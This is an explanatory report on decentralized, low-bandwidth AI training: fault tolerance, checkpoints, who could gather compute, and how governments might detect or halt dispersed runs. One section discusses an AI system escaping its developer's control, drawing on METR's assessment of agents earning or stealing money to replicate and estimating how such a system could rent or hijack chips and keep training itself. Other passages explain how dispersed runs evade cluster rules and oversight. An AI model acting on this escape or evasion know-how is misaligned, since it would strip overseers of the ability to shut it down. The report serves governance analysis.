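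A run that continues without the lost replicas may need new settings, since each update draws on less data. Salpekar and colleagues got the steadiest results by scaling the learning rate by the square root of the share of replicas still working. With four of eight replicas left, the rate would be 71% of the original.

### Losing the synchronizer

Decoupled DiLoCo can keep training after losing any replica, but every exchange depends on the synchronizer. Because the synchronizer does only simple arithmetic, the team runs it on ordinary processors, which the team considers highly stable. The synchronizer is split into shards, one for each replica. When a replica fails, its shard stays in place and the exchange goes ahead without that replica's changes.

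This protects against broken AI chips but not necessarily against a power cut. If a shard is in the same building as its replica, a cutoff takes out both, and the remaining shards lose a part of the system that was designed to persist. If all the shards are together in another building, that building is a new chokepoint, much smaller than a site full of AI chips. The failure tests removed chips from replicas and left the synchronizer running, so neither case was tested. All the parts also depend on Pathways, Google's software for allocating chips and moving data between them.

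If the synchronizer were lost, each replica would keep training its own full copy of the model, because the replicas do not wait for its updates, and the copies would drift apart. How soon the drift would harm the model is uncertain. In the original DiLoCo tests, going 1,000 steps between exchanges made the model only slightly worse, and at 20 seconds per step, 1,000 steps take about five and a half hours. If the synchronizer came back the same day, the outage might therefore do little harm, although those tests used small models with different settings.

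Replacing the synchronizer's hardware should be easy. The synchronizer has to store the shared parameters and the outer momentum, which take up 40 gigabytes for a 5-billion-parameter model at 32 bits and fit on one ordinary server. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need about 5.4 terabytes, which would fit on a handful of servers. The company would also need software ready to start a new synchronizer at another site and reconnect the replicas to it.

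Other designs have no synchronizer. In the version of DiLoCo where replicas compute the average among themselves, one broken link can abort the whole exchange, according to *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*. It proposes that replicas mix their parameters only approximately, so that no exchange needs every replica. In *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026), each replica exchanges with a few others at a time, and slower or poorly connected replicas do fewer training steps between exchanges. A failure then affects only the replicas that were due to exchange with the missing one, provided the software can skip or reschedule the exchange. The drawback is that the replicas never all have exactly the same parameters.

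### Snapshots and restart

If too much fails at once, the run has to restart from a saved copy. The Google DeepMind team calls this an "important fallback strategy" for extreme failures. Saving is harder than in a conventional run because the replicas are at different steps and updates are always in transit. If each machine saved on its own schedule, the copies might be inconsistent. For example, one replica's copy could include an update that the synchronizer had not yet produced when its own copy was saved.

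The system therefore coordinates the copies without stopping training. At set intervals, the synchronizer saves its parameters and momentum, and its next messages tell the replicas to save theirs. It also records any messages already in transit so that it can replay them after a restart. The snapshot is complete once every working replica has confirmed. It leaves out failed replicas, which copy their state from a healthy one after a restart.

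A snapshot helps after a cutoff only if it is stored somewhere the cutoff does not reach. Each part of the system writes to its own directory, and a company could keep all the directories in one storage center or copy them abroad. Copying takes little time compared with training. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, one replica's parameters and optimizer state take up about 8 terabytes at 32-bit precision, and a 5 Gbps link can transfer them in 3.6 hours. Even if every site closed on the same day, a company with a recent copy elsewhere would lose only the training done since that copy was made, and could resume whenever it found enough chips.

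## How much computing power could be gathered outside the largest sites, and by whom

A company with a recent copy of its model can resume training wherever it finds enough chips, so the supply of chips matters as much as the training method. Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that bandwidth was unlikely to limit training over the internet anytime soon. It still expected that, for the rest of the decade, decentralized projects would gather too few chips to match the leading companies.

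Epoch AI's bandwidth argument starts from INTELLECT-1, a training run that sent 8 bits per value. Sending 4 bits, and only a quarter of the values, would make the messages eight times smaller, so the same links could serve a model eight times larger. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the model, so the run would use 8 × 8 = 64 times as much computing. Sending data in the background would allow the model to double in size again, which would quadruple the computing. The total would be 256 times INTELLECT-1's computing, or 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

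That total is too high, because the two savings overlap. A larger run uses more chips, which finish each round sooner and leave less time to exchange data while they compute. Applying Epoch AI's own rule for this effect to both savings gives a gain of about 85-fold, or 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. But developers can also use faster links and compress the data further than this estimate assumes. Covenant-72B's replicas already sent 36 times less data per parameter than INTELLECT-1's. Epoch AI's conclusion about bandwidth is therefore still reasonable.

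### The gap to the largest runs

By December 2025, the largest decentralized training runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the computing used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI found that such runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the leading companies' runs were growing 5-fold a year. At those rates, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in five to five and a half years.

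Decentralized training fell behind this trend in 2026. Another 20-fold increase would have brought the record to about 10²⁵ FLOP by December, but Covenant-72B, the largest run known to have finished during the year, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. One slow year is weak evidence about a trend made up of a few large jumps, though it shows how uncertain the forecast is.

The leading companies disclose little about their training runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that these runs grow 4- to 5-fold a year, but it has limited data after early 2025. If that growth continued, the gap has widened from 1,000-fold to 4,000- or 5,000-fold.

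The difference in speed between decentralized networks and leading data centers may also be larger than Epoch AI first estimated. Epoch AI put Covenant AI's network, then the largest in operation, at 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, about 300 times slower than a leading data center. But the total computing used to train Covenant-72B, divided by the three months of training, comes to only about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, which would make the network about 5,000 times slower.

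### Chips outside the largest site

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations each can theoretically perform per second. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. The measure leaves out memory and network links, which also determine how useful a chip is for dispersed training.

In December 2025, Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide, of which the largest site had about 300,000, or less than 2%. According to Epoch AI, about 20.2 million were in operation by the end of March 2026, and New Carlisle had 690,000 of them, or 3.4%.

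Colossus 2 has since become the largest site by computing power. A comparison in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts it at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The computing power added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). If that growth continued, chip makers had sold roughly 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026, and Colossus 2 has a little under 3% of them. In one quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.

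About 97% of the world's AI computing power is outside the largest site, but most of it belongs to a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The remaining 29%, or nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, is five times what Colossus 2 has, but it is divided among smaller cloud companies, AI developers and many other owners.

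Most of these chips are already in use. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the rest probably goes to smaller developers, to running open models, and to other uses such as video generation, robotics and choosing what people see on social media. Some chips may stand idle for long periods, but rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026, which suggests that spare capacity is scarce. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. A decentralized project would have to outbid such customers or use hours that nobody else wants.

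### The Folding@home comparison

Folding@home is a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move. At its peak, it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. Epoch AI calculates what a network of that speed could do in 100 days:

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is about what it took to train GPT-4 or Llama 3, and a twenty-fifth of what Grok 4 took.

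Kryś and colleagues warn against converting Folding@home's speed directly into training speed, because the two involve very different calculations. Folding@home can give each volunteer a separate piece of work, whereas machines training one model must keep combining their results. The conversion also assumes that the network would stay for 100 days at the peak it reached early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people wanted to help with research on the virus.

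But the comparison may underestimate the hardware that volunteers own today. At its peak, Folding@home ran on about 280,000 graphics cards, which supplied 94% of its speed, and 4.8 million ordinary processors. Graphics cards have since become much faster at AI work. The roughly 100 machines in Pluralis-8B together trained at about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At the same speed per machine, 280,000 of them would reach about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, ten times Epoch AI's figure.

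But nobody knows how to make 280,000 machines train one model efficiently. Pluralis-8B admitted only about 60 volunteers at a time.

### The Bitcoin comparison

Bitcoin shows how much a decentralized network can grow when it pays its participants. Its miners run machines that compete to solve numerical puzzles for new coins. Epoch AI values their equipment and buildings at about $30 billion, based on one mining company's costs. The same money would buy an AI data center of about a gigawatt, which could do a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times the compute used to train Grok 4.

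This compares investment, not hardware. Bitcoin miners use chips that can perform only one kind of calculation, so they would have to buy different chips to train a model. They would also need a reason to do so. The Bitcoin network can check a miner's answer almost instantly and pays for it automatically. A contribution to training is harder to check, and a model that anyone can download for free may not earn enough to repay the people who trained it.

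The $30 billion that Bitcoin's miners have invested in total is also no longer an exceptional sum. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, the company would spend about as much as the miners in nine months.

Based on the two comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that decentralized networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger. If training runs also became longer, the networks could train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much computing as in 2025. At the current growth rate of 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years, although Epoch AI says that rate could last three to six. On these figures, decentralized training would reach its limit before it caught up.

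### What 10,000 replicas would cost

A network of many small sites would also use its chips less efficiently. Epoch AI starts from its estimate that going from one replica to eight is like dividing the training computing by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase did the same, 10,000 replicas would need

1.5^(log₈ 10,000) = 1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

times as much computing as a single site to produce an equally good model.

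Epoch AI's estimate for 10,000 replicas goes far beyond the experiments it is based on, which used at most 8. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to the same experiments gives a factor of about 9 instead of 6. Later tests used up to 128 replicas, but only with a very small model, and the loss rose by 16.5%, compared with the formula's prediction of about 6%. Larger models tolerate more replicas, however, so the true factor for a leading model could be higher or lower than Epoch AI's estimate.

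Much depends on the batch size. If DeepSeek-V3's batches were split among 10,000 replicas, each would get only about 6,300 tokens per step. That is a fifth of what each replica had when a 512-million-parameter model did badly with 64 replicas. The larger batches in Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt run would give each replica about 110,000 tokens.

A developer can reduce the penalty by using fewer, larger sites. By the same rule, training with 23 replicas would need about 1.8 times as much computing as training with one. A company avoids this penalty if it connects its 23 sites with enough fiber to synchronize at every step.

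### The same power in more places

Dispersing a training run spreads its electricity demand over more places but does not reduce it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data centers had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

Suppose a developer wants to finish a training run that would take 100,000 H100-equivalents at one site 100 days. To get an equally good model in the same time, a developer using DiLoCo at more sites needs extra chips to make up for the penalty, and those chips need power too:

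| Sites | Extra computing | H100-equivalents | Power per site | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 100,000 | 110 MW | 110 MW |
| 8 | 1.5× | 150,000 | 21 MW | 165 MW |
| 10,000 | 6× | 600,000 | 66 kilowatts | 660 MW |

Each of the 10,000 sites uses about as much electricity as 50 American homes, so almost any local grid could supply it. But together they use six times as much as the single site, and the developer needs six times as many chips.

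The trade can still be worthwhile for a company that cannot get enough power in one place. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* suggests this is true of the 5-gigawatt runs that experts predict for 2030.

### Volunteers and small companies

The groups that might try to gather chips outside the largest sites start from very different positions:

| Group | H100-equivalents |
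|---|---|
| Covenant-72B's participants, 20 at a time | about 400 |
| Someone renting H100s for $200 million a year, at $2 an hour each | 11,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger data center, November 2026 | 81,000 |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1.2 million |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million |
| All owners in China, end of 2025 | about 2 million |

Colossus 2 alone has more than 2,000 times as much computing power as Covenant-72B's participants had. Potential volunteers own far more hardware than any project has used, but few have offered it, and most people lack a graphics card with enough memory for a run like Pluralis-8B.

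The companies that organize these runs cannot easily buy the missing chips. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the best-known startups in the field had raised about $145 million between them. At its 2026 rate, Anthropic spends that much on computing in less than a day and a half.

But decentralized projects can produce capable models without matching the leading companies. A training run the size of Epoch AI's Folding@home estimate would use as much computing as GPT-4 did, and developers have since learned to train better models with the same amount. Epoch AI expects such projects to produce larger open models that trail the leading ones, perhaps not by much.

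### Large companies

The leading companies already have more chips than any one site can hold. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, while the world's largest data center had 470,000. If OpenAI could have used all its chips in one training run, it would have had almost four times the computing power of the largest site.

OpenAI could not have spared all of its chips. According to Epoch AI, about half of its computing in 2025 went to running models for users. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. Training across sites is still valuable because it lets the company use whatever chips are free. Google DeepMind and Meta have studied these methods partly as a way to reuse older hardware.

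Few other companies could do the same. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told *Transformer* that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a leading model, even counting all their locations.

The number of chips left for everyone else depends on how fast the leading companies grow. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start from 20% and their computing grows fourfold a year while the world's triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Other owners could still have more chips than they do now, because the total would have grown so much, but they would be further behind the two companies.

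### States

A government can order companies to pool their chips, so it could gather more computing power than any volunteer project could. China has the strongest reason to do this, because US export controls limit its supply of advanced chips and no Chinese site has nearly as much computing power as the largest American ones.

Cottier and Bye used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Its AI buildings could supply 286 MW to their computing hardware. The buildings in operation had about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, though the figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power. Only two of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

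China as a whole has far more. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone there, compared with 72% to the United States. Ten percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 would be about 2 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice what Colossus 2 has now. If the government could use half of these chips for one run, it would have almost as much computing power as the largest American site. Since few Chinese sites are large, it would have to combine dozens of them, and either connect them with plenty of fiber or accept the losses that come with many replicas. It would also have to take the chips from the companies now using them.

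Low-bandwidth training cannot make up for a shortage of chips, but smuggling can add to the supply. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers brought $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. At the hardware prices in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, that would buy about 74,000 current Nvidia chips, with the computing power of about 185,000 H100s. Smugglers probably charge more, so the real total may be lower, but it could still exceed the Horinger site's. Smuggled chips are likely to arrive in small batches and end up in different places, and low-bandwidth methods make chips scattered this way more useful for training.

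Spreading out a training run would help a government use scattered chips and would protect the run from foreign sabotage or attack. The government does not need to do this to guard against a domestic cutoff, because it controls its own power grid.

### An AI system acting without authorization

An AI system that escaped its developer's control would have to rent chips, buy them or break into other people's machines. In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, assessed "rogue replication", in which AI agents earn or steal money and use it to run more and more copies of themselves. It found no decisive barrier that would keep sufficiently capable agents from doing this on a large scale.

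The assessment is about running models, which is much easier to disperse than training them. Each copy of a model can run alone on a rented server, and losing one server doesn't affect the others. Servers training a model have to keep combining their results, and each needs several times as much memory as it would to run the model.

Training also takes far more computing. With $200 million a year, such a system could rent about 11,000 H100s at $2 an hour. At 30% of their theoretical 8-bit speed, they would need about two and a half years to match Grok 4's training run. If they were in separate eight-chip servers, with one replica on each, training would take about ten years under Epoch AI's rule for how much extra computing many replicas need. By then, the model would be long out of date, and cloud companies and chip sellers would have had years to notice the customer and refuse further business.

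Stolen computing power would be cheaper but less dependable, because owners can disconnect their machines once they discover the intrusion. The skills to break in are becoming more common. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox in offline tests, for about $1,000 each. Those attacks could read files on a visitor's computer, which is much easier than taking over thousands of AI chips and using them for months.

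Improving an existing model is a more realistic goal. An escaped system would already have its own parameters, so it would not need to repeat pretraining. It could use dispersed reinforcement learning, as INTELLECT-2 did, though it is unclear how much that run improved the model. *Transformer* identifies reinforcement learning as the development most likely to make dispersed training harder to monitor, but Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, told the publication that the effects are highly uncertain.

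### Who gains most

Lawful developers probably gain more computing power from these methods than anyone else, because they have the most chips to link. As Kryś and colleagues argue, low-communication training changes how developers can use chips but does not reduce the number they need, and large companies can quickly adopt any improvement a decentralized project discovers. Large companies can also afford chips with very fast memory, which accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

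Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo add less computing power for small groups than for large companies, but they make a bigger difference to what small groups can do. A large company could instead pay for fiber to train across several sites. Covenant-72B's participants did not have that option, and could not have trained a model of that size together without these methods.

For a government that wants to be able to stop dangerous training, the size of the largest decentralized run may matter more than how much smaller it is than the leading companies' runs. Epoch AI points out that rules enforced through large data centers cannot cover models that people can train without them. In 2026, that meant models trained with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. If the Folding@home comparison holds, that figure could eventually be 40 times as high.

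## Which means of stopping a dispersed run remain

A government that considers a model too dangerous can try to prevent its training or stop the run partway. Kryś and colleagues use "shutdownability" to mean the option of halting a model's training or use if people misuse the model or it is misaligned (pursues goals its developers did not intend). They expect decentralized training to weaken this option, because a true peer-to-peer run would have no obvious place to intervene.

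Preventing a run is more dependable than stopping one, because organizers who have a saved copy out of the government's reach can resume wherever they find enough chips. A finished model is even harder to contain. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training leaves copies on many machines. Nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted them all. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that advocates an international halt to the development of more capable AI.

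### Compute thresholds and cluster rules

Laws on powerful AI models often apply above a compute threshold, a total amount of computing used in training. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of models above it must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets the line at 10²⁶ FLOP and requires transparency and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million. Neither law forbids developers to cross the line. A treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 would ban pretraining above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

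No known training run over the internet has reached the EU's or California's legal threshold for computing. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's threshold and a two-hundredth of California's. It would have fallen within the treaty's monitored range.

A cluster rule instead covers chips in one place. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, about as much as 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The order applied only if the links between the machines were faster than 100 Gbps, and a later proposal to implement it would have raised this to 300 Gbps. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The proposed treaty would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which is about 6,000 times lower than the order's threshold.

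Spreading a run across many sites does not take it outside a compute threshold, because the total compute is the same, but the total is hard to check. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. When a run fills one large building, a regulator can at least compare the developer's figure with the building's power supply, but when it uses many sites, the regulator first has to know which ones took part.

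A cluster rule fails more directly, since every site in a large run could be below the limit. The executive order's condition about fast links made this worse, because sites connected at 1 Gbps would not have counted as one cluster even if they trained a single model together.

### Four views of the problem

In 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball predicted in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that compute thresholds would not last. Because computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold eventually covers small companies. If lawmakers raise it, they exempt models that, because of better methods, are as capable as the large models of a few years earlier. Ball gives the example of models with 8 billion parameters that matched GPT-4 on important tests 18 months after it came out.

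Ball also objected that dispersed training could evade proposed rules that would have made cloud companies check the identity of customers who rent enough computing to train a large model. If each facility counts only its own share, a customer who uses several may never reach the limit.

The first two objections, which are the stronger ones, apply equally to a run in a single building. The third applies to rules that count each facility separately, and a rule can avoid it by adding up linked sites. Ball also doubted whether training would work across different companies' data centers or different types of chip. Both have since worked, though in runs far smaller than the leading ones.

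Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz considered such fears overstated. In their view, governments can watch the few companies that own enough chips to train a leading model by tracking chip purchases and having cloud companies share their records. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, which reports their views, adds that secret data centers would need huge amounts of fiber between them, and that the construction would be easy to notice.

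The argument about ownership has held up well, since five companies own most of the world's AI computing. The argument about fiber is weaker. It holds for sites that synchronize at every step, but DiLoCo lets sites train together over connections they can rent.

Kryś and colleagues argue that dispersed runs are harder to detect and stop but still need as many chips as centralized ones, so export controls remain useful. They also suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind the leading ones and society develops good enough defenses against misuse.

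Barnett is more worried, listing dispersed training among 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rating the loss as difficult to reverse. A government could respond by monitoring smaller sites, but that would make the controls more intrusive. The danger also depends on other losses, because better training methods matter more if governments have already lost track of many chips.

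Much of the disagreement is over how much computing a dangerous model takes. If only the largest runs are dangerous, governments can concentrate on about a dozen companies. But the computing needed for any given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates that Barnett cites. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the computing that Grok 4 did. If the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, a run of that size could match Grok 4 after a little over six years. If it falls by a factor of 60, that would take about 20 months. Groups outside those dozen or so companies could then train a model as capable as Grok 4, even if decentralized runs never grew.

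### Finding hidden runs

Robi Rahman, also at MIRI, estimates in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers could exceed every existing compute threshold using only small sites, though at a higher cost than in one data center. Rahman then judges how well six countermeasures would work against private groups and against states, and how much they would burden everybody else:

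| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower rewards | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration of sites by memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No |
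| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and when it changes hands. It is well suited to policing dispersed training because dispersed runs are less efficient and need more chips, so their organizers have more purchases to explain. Chips could also help confirm their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a request that only that chip can answer and times the reply. No signal travels more than 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds is at most 300 kilometers away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years.

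Such a check can show that a chip has left the country, but it is too coarse to identify a building, so an inspector needs the address in the registry for that. Many existing chips also lack the firmware for the check. Sales are growing so fast that newer chips could soon provide most of the world's AI computing, but the older ones would still be enough for many large runs.

Existing cluster rules count only computing speed, although memory limits the size of the model a site can train. Rahman would close this gap by requiring owners to register any site with more memory or more computing power than 16 H100s. This would exempt ordinary research workstations and single eight-chip servers. Rahman estimates the requirement would raise the cost of an illegal run at the EU's threshold by about half, without making the run impossible.

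Whistleblower rewards could help expose a dispersed run, because it needs people to buy, install and repair machines in many places, and any of them might report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial violations 10–30% of the resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Rahman proposes extending them to reports of illegal training runs. Rewards would work less well against a foreign state, whose employees are harder to reach and protect.

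Inspections have a precedent in nuclear arms control, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's sites up to 18 times a year. Inspectors may find evidence at one training site that leads them to the rest. But they would have to visit all the suspected sites at the same time, because a run that tolerates lost machines could otherwise continue elsewhere. Inspectors are also expensive, and a state may refuse to admit them to military sites.

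The two rejected measures would affect many people who have nothing to do with AI. A bandwidth cap could work only if it slowed ordinary home connections far below today's speeds. Traffic monitoring would do less damage but achieve very little, because most internet traffic is encrypted and the amounts of data involved are not unusual. Barnett still lists help from internet providers as a possible response, but concedes that a competent opponent might defeat it.

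These ratings are one researcher's judgments, and they concern runs whose organizers want to stay hidden. INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B were public projects. A government could learn about a run like those without a whistleblower, but to stop it, the government would need a way to reach the people and machines involved.

### What a government could act on

A government can act on the chips, the accounts through which people rent them, the organizers, the participants or the network. The speeds in this table are rough:

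| Lever | Whom it reaches | How fast it acts | Cost to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Anyone who needs new chips | Months to years | Delays and paperwork for lawful buyers |
| Cloud accounts | People who rent chips | Hours, once somebody identifies the account | Low, unless the provider closes the wrong account |
| Organizers and their services | The company or group behind the run | Hours to days, if they are within the government's jurisdiction | Low |
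| Participants | Owners of the machines | Weeks or longer if they are in many countries | Low for each order, but a run may need many |
| Public internet | Everyone connected | At once | Extreme |

Controlling the chip supply mainly helps prevent a run. The other means can stop one already under way, but they differ greatly in how much of the run they would reach.

### Chip supply

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 shows how chip controls can cover dispersed sites. Existing controls limited shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still remotely use such chips located in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the new rule as a way to stop these companies from using American chips to train advanced models.

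The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that provides significant computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is about the computing power of 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the government counts computing power across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources and work as one.

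The rule adds up linked sites, which avoids the main weakness of earlier cluster rules. It is less clear whether it would cover independent sites that exchange data only every half hour over the ordinary internet. Companies can comment on the definition until January 19, 2027. In any case, the rule would not have covered a project as small as Covenant-72B, whose participants had about 400 H100-equivalents at a time.

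The rule is good evidence that the US government still considers chip supply important, though it is too new to show results. A company that gets no new chips falls behind quickly. If Epoch AI's growth estimates held, the world's stock of AI computing more than doubled in the first nine months of 2026, so such a company's share would have fallen by more than half.

The rule acts slowly on computing that companies already rent, because data centers have 90 days, about as long as Covenant-72B took to train, to get a license for services they were providing before the rule. The rule also affects lawful buyers. Companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses for advanced chips, because the US government sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the sale. Retailers and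 social media companies can still provide recommendations to their users without a license.

Some restricted chips also get past export controls, and governments change the controls. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, nearly one and a half times what the computing hardware at New Carlisle can draw. In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on selling China chips such as Nvidia's H200. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

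Barnett recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead, so that chips are easier to track. Keeping chip production concentrated would also help, since a government can track new chips more easily when they come from a few factories. But relying on cloud access would make small buyers dependent on large cloud companies, and decentralized projects are trying to reduce that dependence.

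### Limits inside the chips

Future chips could carry controls that work after the chips are sold. One proposal would give each chip a license that expires unless an authority renews it. In a version Ansari describes, a chip without a valid license would run at 1% of its normal speed. This could stop a run at hundreds of sites without anyone visiting them, as long as the licenses expired soon enough.

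No AI chips with such a system exist today. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop one, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Older chips would keep working without licenses. The political objection may be even harder to overcome, because the authority that issues the licenses could also disable chips in hospitals, companies and rival countries. Some designs would require several governments to agree before anyone could do this, but nobody has worked out the details.

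Rahman writes that limiting communication outside an approved group of chips, which Sastry and colleagues also suggested, would directly block the exchanges that DiLoCo needs. That seems doubtful at the limit Ansari reports, 1 gigabyte per second (8 Gbps), because INTELLECT-1 trained over links of at most 4 Gbps.

### Cloud accounts

Cloud companies can cut off customers much faster, and they already suspend accounts for other reasons. They record how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much data the chips exchange. A regulator could ask for a warning when a customer approaches a compute threshold. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, would take about 7 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their theoretical 16-bit speed.

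But each company sees only its own customers. Kryś and colleagues say that a run split among several providers would be difficult to detect unless the providers shared information, and that work on customer checks and monitoring is not progressing fast enough. Providers have no control over machines that participants own, and customers may be able to move to a provider in another country.

A provider also has to identify the right job. Ansari reports that software can recognize AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. Those tests used ordinary jobs, and nobody has systematically tested the software on jobs designed to be misclassified. Even if the software recognized AI training perfectly, the provider would still not know whether a job was part of a forbidden run or a lawful one. A provider that acted on suspicion alone could interrupt the work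 of hospitals or universities.

### Organizers and their services

Ordering the company to stop is the simplest way to end a run that one company has spread across several data centers, and it doesn't affect other users of the grid. A government can do this only if it has the legal power to issue the order and the company is within its jurisdiction. If the company is outside its jurisdiction, it would need another government's cooperation.

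Orders to organizers could also have ended, or at least badly disrupted, the decentralized runs so far. Pluralis-8B was the most vulnerable, because its volunteers could not easily have reassembled the model without the company.

Cutting off the services that organizers use is less effective, because a run can replace a lost synchronizer or a storage provider like the one Covenant-72B used. This delays the run, perhaps long enough to find the participants or get a court order, but does not permanently stop it.

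This method works only if the run has an organizer. Kryś and colleagues say that startups intend to build fully decentralized systems. If the startups succeed, an order to the company that wrote the software might have no effect on the machines running it.

### Participants and the No-Off Problem

Alexander Long of Pluralis described the extreme case in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*. A few people can turn off the power in a data center. A model spread over a network of independent owners keeps running as long as enough of them remain to hold it. To shut it down, all the participants would have to withdraw within a short time. Long calls this the No-Off Problem.

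Paying participants would make a dispersed run harder to stop. In the system Long proposes, participants earn a share of the model's income, so they would lose more by leaving as the model became more capable. Stopping the run would also require potential newcomers to turn down the chance to earn. Long adds that a model able to influence people might persuade more of them to contribute computing, even if it were not conscious and had no goals of its own.

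Dispersal makes it much harder to stop people from running a finished model than to stop them from training one. A few remaining machines could keep a finished model available, but a training run loses most of its value well before the last participant leaves. If the authorities had removed 19 of Covenant-72B's 20 servers at the start, training would have taken about five years instead of three months. That would have made the run pointless without reaching every participant, as long as nobody replaced the removed machines. The authorities could also stop a pipelined run by removing every machine that holds a particular stage, unless somebody else had a copy of that stage.

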